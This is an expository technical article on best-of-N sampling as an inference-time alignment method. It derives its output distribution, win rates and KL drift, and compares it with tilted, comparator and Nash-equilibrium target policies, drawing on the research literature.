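# Best-of-N Sampling as an Alignment Method: Sample Count, Selection Rules and the Target Policy

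## What best-of-N sampling is and what it tries to approximate

Best-of-N sampling is a way of getting better answers from a language model without retraining it. The operator draws N responses to the same prompt, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. The returned answers therefore follow a different probability distribution from the model's own. Most of the theory concerns how far this distribution is from the model's and how close it comes to the one the designer intended. Researchers class the method as inference-time alignment because the attempt to match outputs to what people want happens when the model is answering a prompt, not during training.

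### Four answers to one question

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, and N is 4. The model writes four separate answers. Answer A recommends washing the shirt soon. Answer B explains how to blot, rinse with cold water and treat the spot, and warns the reader to test the treatment on a seam. Answer C recommends hot water straight away. Answer D suggests salt, then cold water. A scoring program gives them 0.2, 1.4, −0.5 and 1.1, respectively. The system returns B, the highest-scoring answer, and discards the rest.

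The language model that writes the candidates is called the reference model, or base policy. A policy is any rule that gives a probability distribution over responses for each prompt, so the reference model is one policy and the procedure of drawing four responses and keeping one is another. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) presents the procedure as a three-line algorithm: draw N responses independently, query the scorer for each, and return the top one. The draws are independent because the model writes each response without its earlier responses as input.

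The scorer is usually a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. That number is a proxy for the true reward, which here is whether the advice saves the shirt. Nobody can observe the true reward when choosing a response. Most open-ended questions have this problem, but on some tasks the responses can be checked directly. For example, a programmer with a good test suite can run all N candidate programs and keep one that passes.

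### Where the scores come from

People can say which of two answers is better more easily than they can write an ideal answer, so developers train reward models on pairwise comparisons. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did this at OpenAI for summaries of Reddit posts. They released 64,832 comparisons in which a labeller had picked the better of two summaries. To build the reward model, they took a language model that could already summarise, added a layer that outputs a single number, and trained it to give a higher number to the summary the labeller had picked.

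The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))] = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂))

Here r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A gap of one point means that about 73% of people would choose the higher-scoring response, while the 0.3-point gap between answers B and D above means that about 57% would. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which makes the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible. Comparisons identify only differences in reward, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, not the size of the differences.

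The Bradley-Terry formula is a strong assumption about people's preferences. In an example from *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025), people prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7. The formula then implies that they prefer A to C with probability of about 0.778, but real preferences need not fit this pattern. Human judgements are also noisy. The labellers employed by Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another on about 72% of the training comparisons.

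Some researchers therefore replace the single score with a preference oracle, a function that takes two responses and returns the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. The probabilities for the two orderings must add up to one, so 0.7 for B over D implies 0.3 for D over B, and any response gets 1/2 against itself. The probabilities are otherwise unconstrained. In practice, the oracle is usually another learned model, with its own errors.

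### Measuring what selection changes

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-N returns the bad output only when all N draws are bad, which happens with probability 1/2^N. At N = 4, the bad output has probability 1/16 and the good one 15/16. One can then calculate the standard measures by hand.

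The density ratio is the probability of a response under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The good output has a ratio of (15/16)/(1/2) = 1.875 and the bad one a ratio of 0.125.

The KL divergence combines these ratios into one measure of how far the new policy has drifted from the reference model. It is the average logarithm of the density ratio, with responses weighted by their probability under the new policy. Here it is (15/16) log 1.875 + (1/16) log 0.125, or about 0.46 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Designers want it small because a policy close to the reference model probably keeps that model's other abilities, and because a reward model is most reliable on text similar to its training data.

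The win rate is the probability that a response from one policy beats a response from another, with ties counted as half. In the toy case, best-of-4 wins outright 15/32 of the time and ties half the time, for a win rate of 23/32, or about 72%. Because of the ties, this is below the general maximum of N/(N+1), which is 80% for N = 4. Leaderboards often use a fixed strong model as the opponent instead of the reference model, so a win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the opponent. Zhang and Ranganath prove that some form of win rate is the only evaluation that respects both the recorded preferences and the frequency with which a model produces each response. Average reward also meets both conditions, but only if Bradley-Terry holds.

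### Selecting answers or changing the weights

Best-of-N entered this literature as a secondary method. Stiennon and colleagues mainly used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the summary model's weights to make high-scoring summaries more likely, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. In an appendix they describe "a simple alternative to reinforcement learning", which is to draw N summaries, score them and keep the best. They tried N from 8 to 512 and included some of the winning summaries in later rounds of human comparison.

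A year later, best-of-N sampling produced the main result of another OpenAI project. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web and write answers with references, then sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers and kept the one that a reward model ranked highest. Human judges preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the same model without selection 68% of the time, compared with 58% for a version trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model. Nakano and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the difference. With 64 attempts, the system can visit many more websites and judge afterwards what it found. The reward model had also been trained mostly on outputs from unselected and best-of-N policies, which may have made it more robust to selection than to reinforcement learning. Best-of-64 also used more computation per question,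 because it generated 64 answers while the reinforcement-learning version generated one.

The main practical difference between reinforcement learning and best-of-N is when they use compute. Reinforcement learning on Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, after which each summary required only one sample. Best-of-64 skips this training but has to draw and score 64 samples for every question, for as long as the system runs. It needs nothing from the reference model except samples, so it works even on a model that a company offers only through an online interface.

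Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also changes the weights. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) removed both the separate reward model and the reinforcement-learning loop. Their loss function uses the comparison data directly to raise the probability of the chosen response against that of the rejected one, with both measured relative to the reference model.

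### Three meanings of "target"

Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty and DPO aim at the same distribution. Both seek the policy that maximises

average reward − β × (KL divergence from the reference model)

where β sets the price of drift. The exact solution is the tilted policy:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The tilted policy multiplies each response's reference probability by an exponential function of its reward, then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to one. Computing Z requires summing over every possible response, which makes sampling directly from the tilted policy impractical. Many papers describe best-of-N as an approximation to this policy.

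In the two-output example, a tilted policy can match best-of-4 exactly. With rewards of 1 and 0, a β of about 0.37 gives the good output a probability of 15/16, the same as best-of-4. The match can fail with three outputs. If they are equally likely and have rewards 0, 1 and 2, best-of-4 returns them with probabilities 1/81, 15/81 and 65/81, so the first step up in reward multiplies the probability by 15 and the second by about 4.3. A tilted policy multiplies the probability by the same factor at each step, whatever β is. The mismatch arises because best-of-N depends only on the order of the rewards, while the tilted policy depends on their size. If the top reward were 200 instead of 2, the best-of-4 probabilities would stay the same, but the tilted policy would put nearly all its probability on that output.

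Other authors take as their target an arbitrary comparator policy, meaning any policy that gives better answers than the reference model. It could be an imaginary chatbot that always gives answer B. Nobody has to be able to build it. The aim is to do nearly as well as the comparator, and the shortfall is the regret, which Huang and colleagues measure in true reward. What matters then is coverage, the average density ratio of the comparator's own responses against the reference model. If the reference model produces answer B once in 50 attempts, a comparator that always gives B has a coverage value of 50, and a selection method should expect to need something like 50 draws before B turns up at all. (A high value, confusingly, means poor coverage.)

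The remaining kind of target is used with the preference oracle. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) define it as an equilibrium policy, one that no other policy beats on average. Their motivating example has three possible answers and a population split into three equal groups. Each group has one firm preference and is otherwise indifferent: one prefers the second answer to the first, another the first to the third, and another the third to the second. Across the whole population, each of those preferences wins two times in three. A policy that always gives the same answer therefore loses to some other answer two times in three, while a policy that mixes the three equally scores exactly 1/2 against everything. Because the population's preferences form a cycle, no set of scores for the individual answers can represent them.

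### Why the target changes the verdict

"How good is best-of-N?" has no answer until someone names the target, and the published answers differ accordingly.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) finds no general guarantee that best-of-N comes close to the tilted policy for a fixed N. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) finds that the KL divergence between the two policies, divided by response length, falls to zero as responses grow long and N grows exponentially with their length. These results are compatible because the second describes a limit, so it offers little assurance at N = 16. The resemblance matters to a designer who wants to preview what reinforcement learning would produce, but it may not matter to one who only wants good answers.

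When best-of-N is judged against a comparator policy, only the quality of its responses matters, not how closely it resembles that policy, and the result depends on how quality and reward-model error are measured. Huang and colleagues use expected true reward, measure the reward model's error by its average squared size, and find that best-of-N can fall short of the best achievable guarantee even when N is well tuned. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use win rate, measure error by how often the reward model ranks a pair of responses in the wrong order, and find that tuned best-of-N is optimal. Block co-wrote both papers, and the later one attributes the difference in results to their different assumptions.

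How far best-of-N falls short of a comparator policy depends on whether the gap is measured in expected reward or win rate. Suppose the reference model's typical answers have a reward of 1, best-of-N returns one with a reward of 2, and the comparator returns one with a reward of 10. Best-of-N trails the comparator by 8 in expected reward, but both beat the reference model every time, so their win rates are equal. Sriraman and Block argue for win rate because reward models learn from comparisons, so the size of a "true" reward may be an artefact of the fitted model. This argument is persuasive for chat, but less so where the reward measures a real quantity, such as a program's running time.

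Plain best-of-N can fail to approximate an equilibrium policy, even with more samples. Munos and colleagues show that if, in the three-group example, the group that prefers the second answer to the first is slightly smaller than the others, a Bradley-Terry reward model scores the first answer slightly higher than the rest. Best-of-N with a large N will then return the first answer almost every time, although it loses to the second in nearly two comparisons out of three.

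### What the designer controls

The designer of a best-of-N system chooses N and the selection rule. At N = 1, the procedure is equivalent to the reference model. Raising N strengthens the selection but takes more computation per question, and with an imperfect scorer it can eventually make the answers worse. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) treats N as a quantity to estimate from data. One of its procedures picks the N with the highest estimated quality from a short list of candidates. A more cautious one picks the N whose improvement over the reference model has the highest lower confidence bound, and uses N = 1 if the data support no improvement.

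Soft best-of-N draws one of the N candidates at random instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. A candidate's probability rises exponentially with its score, and a temperature sets how steeply. At a temperature of 1, the wine-stain scores give answer B a 46% chance and answer D, the runner-up, 34%. As the temperature approaches zero, the rule becomes plain best-of-N. At very high temperatures it picks uniformly, which yields the reference model's own distribution however many candidates there are. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses this uniform selection as a baseline for robot controllers. The temperature lets the designer control how closely the method matches the tilted policy in a way that N alone does not.

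For the equilibrium target, *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) replaces scores with pairwise comparisons. Its Best-of-Nash rule queries a preference oracle on every pair of the N candidates, then computes the mixture of candidates that no other mixture beats on average under the oracle's preferences. With four candidates, this takes six comparisons instead of four scores. With 64, it takes 2,016 comparisons.

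## The exact distribution, win rate and drift for each N

Suppose the scorer is perfect, meaning that it always gives a response the same score and its ranking matches the true reward. We can then calculate exactly how each choice of N changes the model's answers. The distribution derived below holds for any deterministic scorer, because best-of-N depends only on the scores. The ranking needs to match the true reward only if a win by the scorer's ranking is to count as a win in true quality.

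### The probability of each response

For a fixed prompt and a response y, let F(y) be the probability that a response sampled from the reference model scores no higher than y, and let F⁻(y) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no other response has the same score as y, then F(y) − F⁻(y) is the probability of y under the reference model.

Best-of-N returns y or something worse exactly when all N draws score no higher than y. The draws are independent, so this happens with probability F(y)^N. It returns something strictly worse than y with probability F⁻(y)^N. The difference is the probability that it returns y itself:

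π_N(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

Beirami and colleagues prove this by arranging the responses along a line from 0 to 1 in order of score, with the worst on the left, and giving each one a segment as long as its reference probability. Sampling from the reference model is the same as picking a random point on the line and taking the response whose segment contains it. Best-of-N picks N points and keeps the rightmost. The rightmost point lies to the left of a position v with probability v^N, so it falls in the segment between F⁻ and F with the probability above.

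Their paper includes a model with three possible responses, which have reference probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, from worst to best. The values of F are 0.3, 0.9 and 1. At N = 2, the worst response has probability 0.3² = 0.09, the middle one 0.9² − 0.3² = 0.72, and the best 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The best response is now nearly twice as likely as under the reference, and the worst is less than a third as likely. The middle response also gains at N = 2, but its probability then falls to 0.702 at N = 3 and about 0.43 at N = 8. Only the top-scoring response gains from every increase in N.

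### No response gains more than a factor of N

Different responses can share a score. In that case F^N − F⁻^N is the probability of the whole tied group, and random tie-breaking divides it among the members in proportion to their reference probabilities. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, derive the density ratio for this general case:

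π_N(y) / π_ref(y) = (F^N − F⁻^N) / (F − F⁻)

The right-hand side equals F^(N−1) + F^(N−2)·F⁻ + … + (F⁻)^(N−1). Each of these N terms is at most 1, so the ratio never exceeds N. The same bound follows more directly because best-of-N can return y only if at least one of the N draws is y, and the probability of that is at most N times the reference probability of y.

Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as it is under the reference model, however high the answer scores. If the reference model gives a brilliant answer one time in a million, best-of-64 gives it at most 64 times in a million. The same limit applies to a terrible answer that a faulty scorer rates highly.

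Because the ratio depends only on a response's rank, one can estimate it by drawing more responses and counting how many score lower. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* uses this to evaluate best-of-N on models whose owners do not reveal the probabilities of complete responses. For a stored pool of responses, one can calculate exactly how often each would win. If the pool has ten responses with distinct scores and N = 4, there are 210 ways to choose four of them. The top response wins in 84 of these (40%), the runner-up in 56 (27%), and the bottom three never win. Averaging the responses' true rewards, weighted by these percentages, estimates the quality of best-of-4. Recalculating the weights gives an estimate for another N from the same pool. OpenAI's April 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes this estimator.

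When responses are long, each one usually has a tiny probability, so F and F⁻ are almost equal and all N terms of the sum are close to F^(N−1). This gives the continuous form, which Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, use throughout:

π_N(y) = N · F(y)^(N−1) · π_ref(y)

At N = 4, a response near the very top becomes almost four times as likely, and the median response becomes half as likely. The break-even point, where a response's likelihood is unchanged, is at about the 63rd percentile. At N = 64, it is at about the 94th percentile, and the median response's density ratio is below 10⁻¹⁷.

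This concentration makes large N hard to study with reference samples alone. Choi and colleagues calculate that reweighting reference samples to resemble best-of-N output reduces the effective sample size to (2N − 1)/N² of the original, which is 75% at N = 2 and 23% at N = 8. By the same formula it is about 3% at N = 64, so a thousand stored responses provide about as much information as 31 samples drawn directly from best-of-64.

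Choi and colleagues also rewrite the continuous density ratio as exp((N − 1) log F + log N). This has the same form as the tilted policy, with log F in place of the reward and 1/(N − 1) in place of β. Best-of-N is therefore also an exponential tilt, but it depends on a response's rank rather than its raw score. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* sets the two densities equal and shows that the policies coincide exactly only in the special case where log F is a straight-line function of the reward.

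### Win rate and drift when no draws tie

The win rate of best-of-N against the reference model follows from a symmetry argument. Draw N + 1 responses from the reference model, give N of them to the best-of-N procedure and use the last as the opponent's answer. All N + 1 come independently from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the best. The opponent holds the best one with probability 1/(N + 1). Otherwise best-of-N wins, so its win rate is

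N / (N + 1)

For a given N, the win rate is the same for every prompt, model and reward, as long as there are no ties. It therefore measures how strongly the procedure selects, but shows little about how much better the answers are. The formula also assumes that the same reward both selects the answer and decides which answer wins. For N = 64 it gives 98.5%, far above the 68% that WebGPT reports from human judges. An imperfect reward model and noisy human judgements would both lower the win rate.

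*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that best-of-N does at least as well as the reference model at every quantile of reward, so its low-reward answers improve along with its average. This holds because if the reference model scores at or below a given reward with probability F, best-of-N does so with probability F^N, which is never larger.

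In the continuous case, the log density ratio that the KL divergence averages is log N + (N − 1) log F. The winner's position on the line has density N·v^(N−1), and the average of log v under that density is −1/N. Substituting gives

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

OpenAI's post gives an intuition for why the KL divergence of best-of-N is close to log N. Sampling until a response falls in the top 1/N of the distribution gives a KL divergence of exactly log N. Best-of-N is roughly the same, but when N is large, its best draw misses the top 1/N a little over a third of the time. It therefore selects less strongly, and its KL divergence is lower by just under one nat.

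| N | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) | Win-rate gain per extra sample since the row above (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0 | – |
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.193 | 16.7 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.636 | 6.7 |
| 8 | 88.9% | 1.204 | 2.2 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.835 | 0.65 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.174 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.909 | 0.0015 |

The second sample adds 16.7 percentage points to the win rate, while the 936 samples between N = 64 and N = 1,000 add only 1.4. Each doubling of N roughly halves the share of comparisons that best-of-N loses, so the gains in win rate soon become small, but the KL divergence keeps rising by nearly log 2, or 0.69 nats, per doubling. The average reward may still be growing after the win rate levels off if the reference model occasionally writes something exceptional.

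However, the drift grows slowly as N increases. OpenAI calculates that best-of-N would need about 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats. In settings such as summarisation, its researchers had typically reached about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall. They conclude that best-of-N suits small amounts of optimisation.

The usual KL divergence also understates what selection removes, because it averages over the responses that best-of-N still returns. *Information Theoretic Guarantees* covers several other divergences, including the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's responses. In the continuous case it equals N − 1 − log N, which at N = 64 is about 58.8 nats, compared with 3.2 in the usual direction. A designer who wants to keep the variety of the reference model's responses has reason to consider the reverse divergence.

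### Why both formulas are only upper bounds

The expression log N − (N − 1)/N is only an upper bound on the true KL divergence, as Beirami and colleagues prove, but it was used for years as an exact value. They list six works that treat it as an equality. Stiennon and colleagues gave the expression in a 2020 footnote, saying that it can be calculated analytically. OpenAI described it as exact in its post if the distribution has no point masses, meaning that no single outcome has positive probability. Language models do not meet this condition, since every response they can write has positive probability.

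The continuous formula describes the position of the rightmost of N points on the line of segments, which tends to lie towards the right even within a single segment. All the points in a segment stand for the same response, so this tendency within a segment doesn't affect the output, but the formula still includes it as drift. Beirami and colleagues calculate the resulting excess for each segment and show that it is never negative. The true KL divergence is the formula's value minus the sum of these excesses.

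The win rate N/(N + 1) is also an upper bound, because a tie counts as half a win. If k of the N + 1 draws share the top score and k is at least 2, best-of-N ties when the opponent's draw is one of those k, which has probability k/(N + 1), and wins otherwise. The win rate is then 1 − k/(2(N + 1)). This still equals N/(N + 1) when k = 2, and is lower only when three or more draws share the top score.

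A model with two equally likely outputs is an extreme case. Its KL divergence is log 2 minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/2^N, so it never exceeds log 2 (about 0.693 nats), whereas the formula gives 3.17 nats at N = 64 and grows without limit. The win rate is 3/4 − 1/2^(N+1), which levels off at 0.75 while N/(N + 1) approaches 1. Once best-of-N almost always returns the good output, more samples have almost no effect, and the reference model still returns the same output half the time.

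In the three-response model at N = 2, the density ratios are 0.3, 1.2 and 1.9. The KL divergence is

0.09 log 0.3 + 0.72 log 1.2 + 0.19 log 1.9 ≈ 0.145

compared with 0.193 from the formula. To get the win rate, Beirami and colleagues define the calibrated reward of a response as (F + F⁻)/2, the probability that it beats a random reference sample when ties count as half. The win rate of any policy is its average calibrated reward. Here the three values are 0.15, 0.6 and 0.95, so best-of-2 has a win rate of

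0.09 × 0.15 + 0.72 × 0.6 + 0.19 × 0.95 = 0.626

compared with 0.667 from N/(N + 1). The tie argument gives the same answer. All three draws match with probability 0.3³ + 0.6³ + 0.1³ = 0.244, each such match costs 1/6 of a win, and 0.667 − 0.041 is 0.626.

The paper's calibrated rewards for this example, 0.3, 0.75 and 0.95, cannot be right. Calibrated rewards must average one half over the reference model, because any policy has a win rate of one half against itself, but these average 0.635. They would also give best-of-2 a win rate of about 0.75, above the maximum the paper proves. The error is only in the example and does not affect the theorems.

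### When the formulas are close and when they fail

Both formulas are accurate when the N draws are unlikely to include the same response twice. Let c be the probability that two independent draws are identical. Beirami and colleagues prove that, if distinct responses have distinct scores, the KL formula is too high by at most 2N(N − 1)c. The win-rate formula is too high by at most (N − 1)c/2. For a prompt where c is one in a million, the KL error at N = 16 is below 0.0005 nats.

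Gui and colleagues cite the correction but keep the equalities, arguing that the number of possible responses is vast and each has a low probability. This approximation is reasonable when the response is a paragraph of advice or a summary, but poor when the prompt has a short, predictable answer. If the top-scoring response has reference probability ε, the true KL divergence cannot exceed log(1/ε) and the win rate cannot exceed 1 − ε/2. Once N is much larger than 1/ε, the error in the KL formula grows at least as fast as log(Nε).

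Beirami and colleagues tested four prompts from the Alpaca instruction dataset on Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Two prompts produced varied answers. On the other two, one of which was "What is the capital of France?", the formula was well above a tighter upper bound even at N of about 20. The researchers describe these prompts as cherry-picked, so the experiment shows that the problem occurs on a real model but not how often. The formula errs by overstating drift, so when a published curve plots measured win rate against it, the actual trade-off of best-of-N is at least as good as the curve suggests.

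The formulas can fail even when the draws are all worded differently, because the draws can still tie in score. Suppose a test suite grades programs as pass or fail, and the reference model's programs pass one time in five. Even if the model never writes the same program twice, there are only two scores, so the KL divergence cannot exceed log 5, or 1.61 nats, and the win rate cannot exceed 0.9. More generally, Choi and colleagues point out that best-of-N stays close to the reference model, even when N is fairly large, if many responses tie for the top score. An automated judge that gives whole-number grades from 1 to 5 could easily have this effect.

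Drift can also rise in steps, which the formula's smooth curve does not show. In one of Beirami and colleagues' simulations, the three best of 200 responses have probabilities of 0.00001, 0.001 and 0.1, with the rarest scoring highest. The KL divergence levels off once best-of-N reliably finds the third-best response. It rises again at N of about 1,000, when the second-best response starts to turn up, and once more at about 100,000, when the best one does. A plateau in drift therefore does not mean that a larger N is harmless.

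### Estimating the drift

Calculating the true KL divergence requires a sum over every possible response, which is out of reach for a language model. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that needs only the reference probability of the response that best-of-N returns. Call this probability ε. The estimate is

(1 − ε)^N · [log N + (N − 1) log(1 − ε) − (N − 1)/N] + [1 − (1 − ε)^N] · log([1 − (1 − ε)^N]/ε)

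The estimate assumes that the returned response is the best possible one, so it occupies the last stretch of the line, from 1 − ε to 1. The last term is the exact contribution of that stretch, and the term before it applies the continuous formula to the rest of the line. When ε is much smaller than 1/N, the estimate is almost the same as log N − (N − 1)/N. When ε is much larger than 1/N, it is close to log(1/ε), the value at which the drift levels off. The estimate always lies between zero and the value given by the old formula.

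In the two-output model at N = 4, the estimate is 0.499 nats, while the true value is 0.459 and the formula gives 0.636. The estimate improves less on the formula in the three-response model at N = 2, where it averages about 0.174, the true value is 0.145 and the formula gives 0.193. It removes only about 40% of the formula's error in that case.

For a designer who wants to limit drift, an overestimate is safer than an underestimate. Beirami and colleagues prove that the expression is an upper bound on the KL divergence if ε is the probability of the top-scoring response. In practice nobody knows which response that is, so they use the one that best-of-N returned. They conjecture that the average estimate is still an upper bound, and tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical experiments support this, but they do not prove it. Individual estimates can vary a lot when a rare, high-scoring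 response turns up in only some runs, so averaging several is better. The method also needs the reference model's probabilities, so it can't be used with a model that returns only text.

The KL bound extends to blockwise best-of-N, in which the system draws N continuations of a fixed length, keeps the best and continues from there. Each block adds at most log N − (N − 1)/N, so Beirami and colleagues bound the total by that amount times the expected number of blocks. For a 100-token answer written in five blocks with N = 4, the bound on drift is 3.18 nats. Ordinary best-of-64 has about the same bound, but the blockwise method generates only as much text as four complete answers.

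## How close best-of-N comes to the best trade-off between win rate and drift

When no responses tie, best-of-8 beats the reference model 88.9% of the time and drifts from it by a KL divergence of 1.204 nats. Gui and colleagues work out which policy wins most often at each level of drift, and find that best-of-N's win rate is within one percentage point of that policy's for every N.

### The policy with the highest win rate

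Without ties, a policy's win rate is the average of F(y) over its responses, where F(y) is a response's quantile in the reference model's ranking. The task is then to maximise the average quantile at a given KL divergence. The tilted policy solves the same problem for reward, so the answer is the tilted policy with the quantile in place of the reward:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(c · F(y)) / Z, where Z = (e^c − 1)/c

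The constant c does the job of 1/β. At c = 0 the policy is the reference model, and a larger c means stronger selection. Under the reference model, quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the win rate and the drift are simple integrals:

win rate = 1/(1 − e^(−c)) − 1/c

KL = c × (win rate) − log[(e^c − 1)/c]

Neither formula depends on the prompt or the reward. When c is about 2.29, the optimum has a KL of 0.193, the same as best-of-2. Its win rate is then 67.6%, against 66.7% for best-of-2.

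| N | KL of both policies (nats) | Win rate of best-of-N | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.67% | 67.59% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.00% | 80.40% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 88.89% | 88.97% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.12% | 94.13% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.46% | 98.46% |

The gap in win rate is widest at N = 2 and then shrinks roughly as 1/(2N³). It looks somewhat larger when measured as drift. The optimal policy matches best-of-2's two-thirds win rate with 0.173 nats of drift, so best-of-2 drifts about 12% more than necessary. For best-of-8 the excess is about 0.6%.

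The two policies are so close because they weight the best responses in nearly the same way. The logarithm of the density ratio is log N + (N − 1) log F for best-of-N and c·F plus a constant for the optimal policy. Near the top of the ranking, where F is close to 1, log F is almost equal to F − 1, so both logarithms are nearly linear in F. As N grows, almost all the responses from both policies come from this region.

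Best-of-8 and the optimal policy with the same drift differ at the bottom of the ranking. Best-of-8 returns a response from the worst quarter only if all eight draws fall there, which happens once in 65,536 attempts. The optimal policy does so about once in 1,000. Best-of-8 is therefore the better choice for a designer who mainly wants to avoid terrible answers, although its win rate is slightly lower.

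Best-of-N is exactly optimal if drift is measured by a Rényi divergence whose order α depends on N, instead of by the KL divergence. The Rényi divergence approaches the KL divergence as α falls to 1 and penalises large density ratios more heavily as α rises. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with this measure of drift, the policy with the highest expected reward has a density ratio proportional to (r − t)^(1/(α−1)) for rewards r above a threshold t, and zero below it. When the reward is the quantile F, with t = 0 and α = N/(N − 1), the ratio is proportional to F^(N−1), which is the density ratio of best-of-N. No policy with the same Rényi divergence of that order therefore has a higher win rate. The order is 2 for best-of-2 but only 1.016 for best-of-64, which is why best-of-N is almost optimal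 for KL when N is large.

Randomizing the number of draws brings the policy closer to the KL optimum when N is small. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, and uses the result as N. They calculate that its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats above that of the optimal policy with the same expected reward, compared with 0.020 for best-of-2. They assume rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, but the method uses only the order of the scores, so the same results hold for win rate whenever there are no ties. Best-of-Poisson needs 2.36 draws on average to match the win rate of best-of-2.

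### Long responses and the reward-tilted policy

Reinforcement learning aims at the tilted policy that uses the reward itself instead of the quantile. No other policy has a higher expected reward at the same KL divergence. In experiments, however, best-of-N often does better than models trained by reinforcement learning. To explain this, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) show in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that best-of-N approaches the tilted policy when responses are long.

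One analysis uses a simple language model that writes m tokens (pieces of words), each drawn independently from the same distribution. Each kind of token has a fixed reward, and a response's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards. The number of samples is N = e^(mδ), so log N is δ nats per token. The tilted policy also has a drift of δ nats per token.

The argument is based on how often each kind of token appears in a response. Suppose the token frequencies in a response of m tokens have a KL divergence of D from the reference model's token probabilities. The reference model produces such frequencies with a probability of about e^(−mD). Among e^(mδ) draws, frequencies with D below δ are therefore almost certain to appear, and those with D above δ are almost certain not to. Best-of-N returns the highest-reward response among the draws, so its token frequencies approach those with the highest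 reward within a drift of δ, which are the tilted policy's frequencies. The two policies then have the same reward per token in the limit, and Yang and colleagues deduce that the KL divergence between them, divided by m, falls to zero. In an example with three kinds of token and only ten tokens per response, the average frequencies for best-of-3 are already very close to the tilted policy's.

In October 2026, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* extended this result to Markov models, in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. The reward is now a sum of terms that each depend on two adjacent states, where a state is a short stretch of recent text. The model must also be able to reach any state from any other, and it must not be locked into a repeating cycle. With N = e^(mδ), the divergence per token again falls to zero.

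This is more realistic, but the assumptions still exclude most of what a chatbot does. The reward condition allows a penalty for repeated words, but not a score for whether a proof is correct or whether the end of an answer contradicts its beginning, because those depend on the whole text. The response length is also fixed in advance, whereas a chatbot can stop at any point.

The required number of samples is another obstacle. At δ = 0.11, the value in the three-token example, a 100-token response needs about 60,000 samples and a 500-token response about 8 × 10²³. With 64 samples and 500 tokens, δ is only 0.008.

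Dividing by the length also hides differences between whole responses. With independent tokens, the standard deviation of the tilted policy's total reward grows as √m, but best-of-N's total reward barely varies because the maximum of so many draws is nearly always about the same. The total KL divergence can therefore keep growing while the divergence per token goes to zero.

For finite N, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* gives an explicit bound on the divergence between the two policies. With rewards between −M and M, N = e^Δ, and a tilted policy with a KL of Δ and a weight exp(r/λ), the divergence is at most

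√(2π) · M · (e^(2M/λ) − 1)/λ · 1/√N

The factor 1/√N shrinks as N grows, but λ also shrinks as the permitted drift grows, and λ appears in an exponent. If rewards are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and N is 8, the bound is over ten billion nats, while the true divergence is about 0.54 nats. With rewards spread this way, the bound gets worse as N rises.

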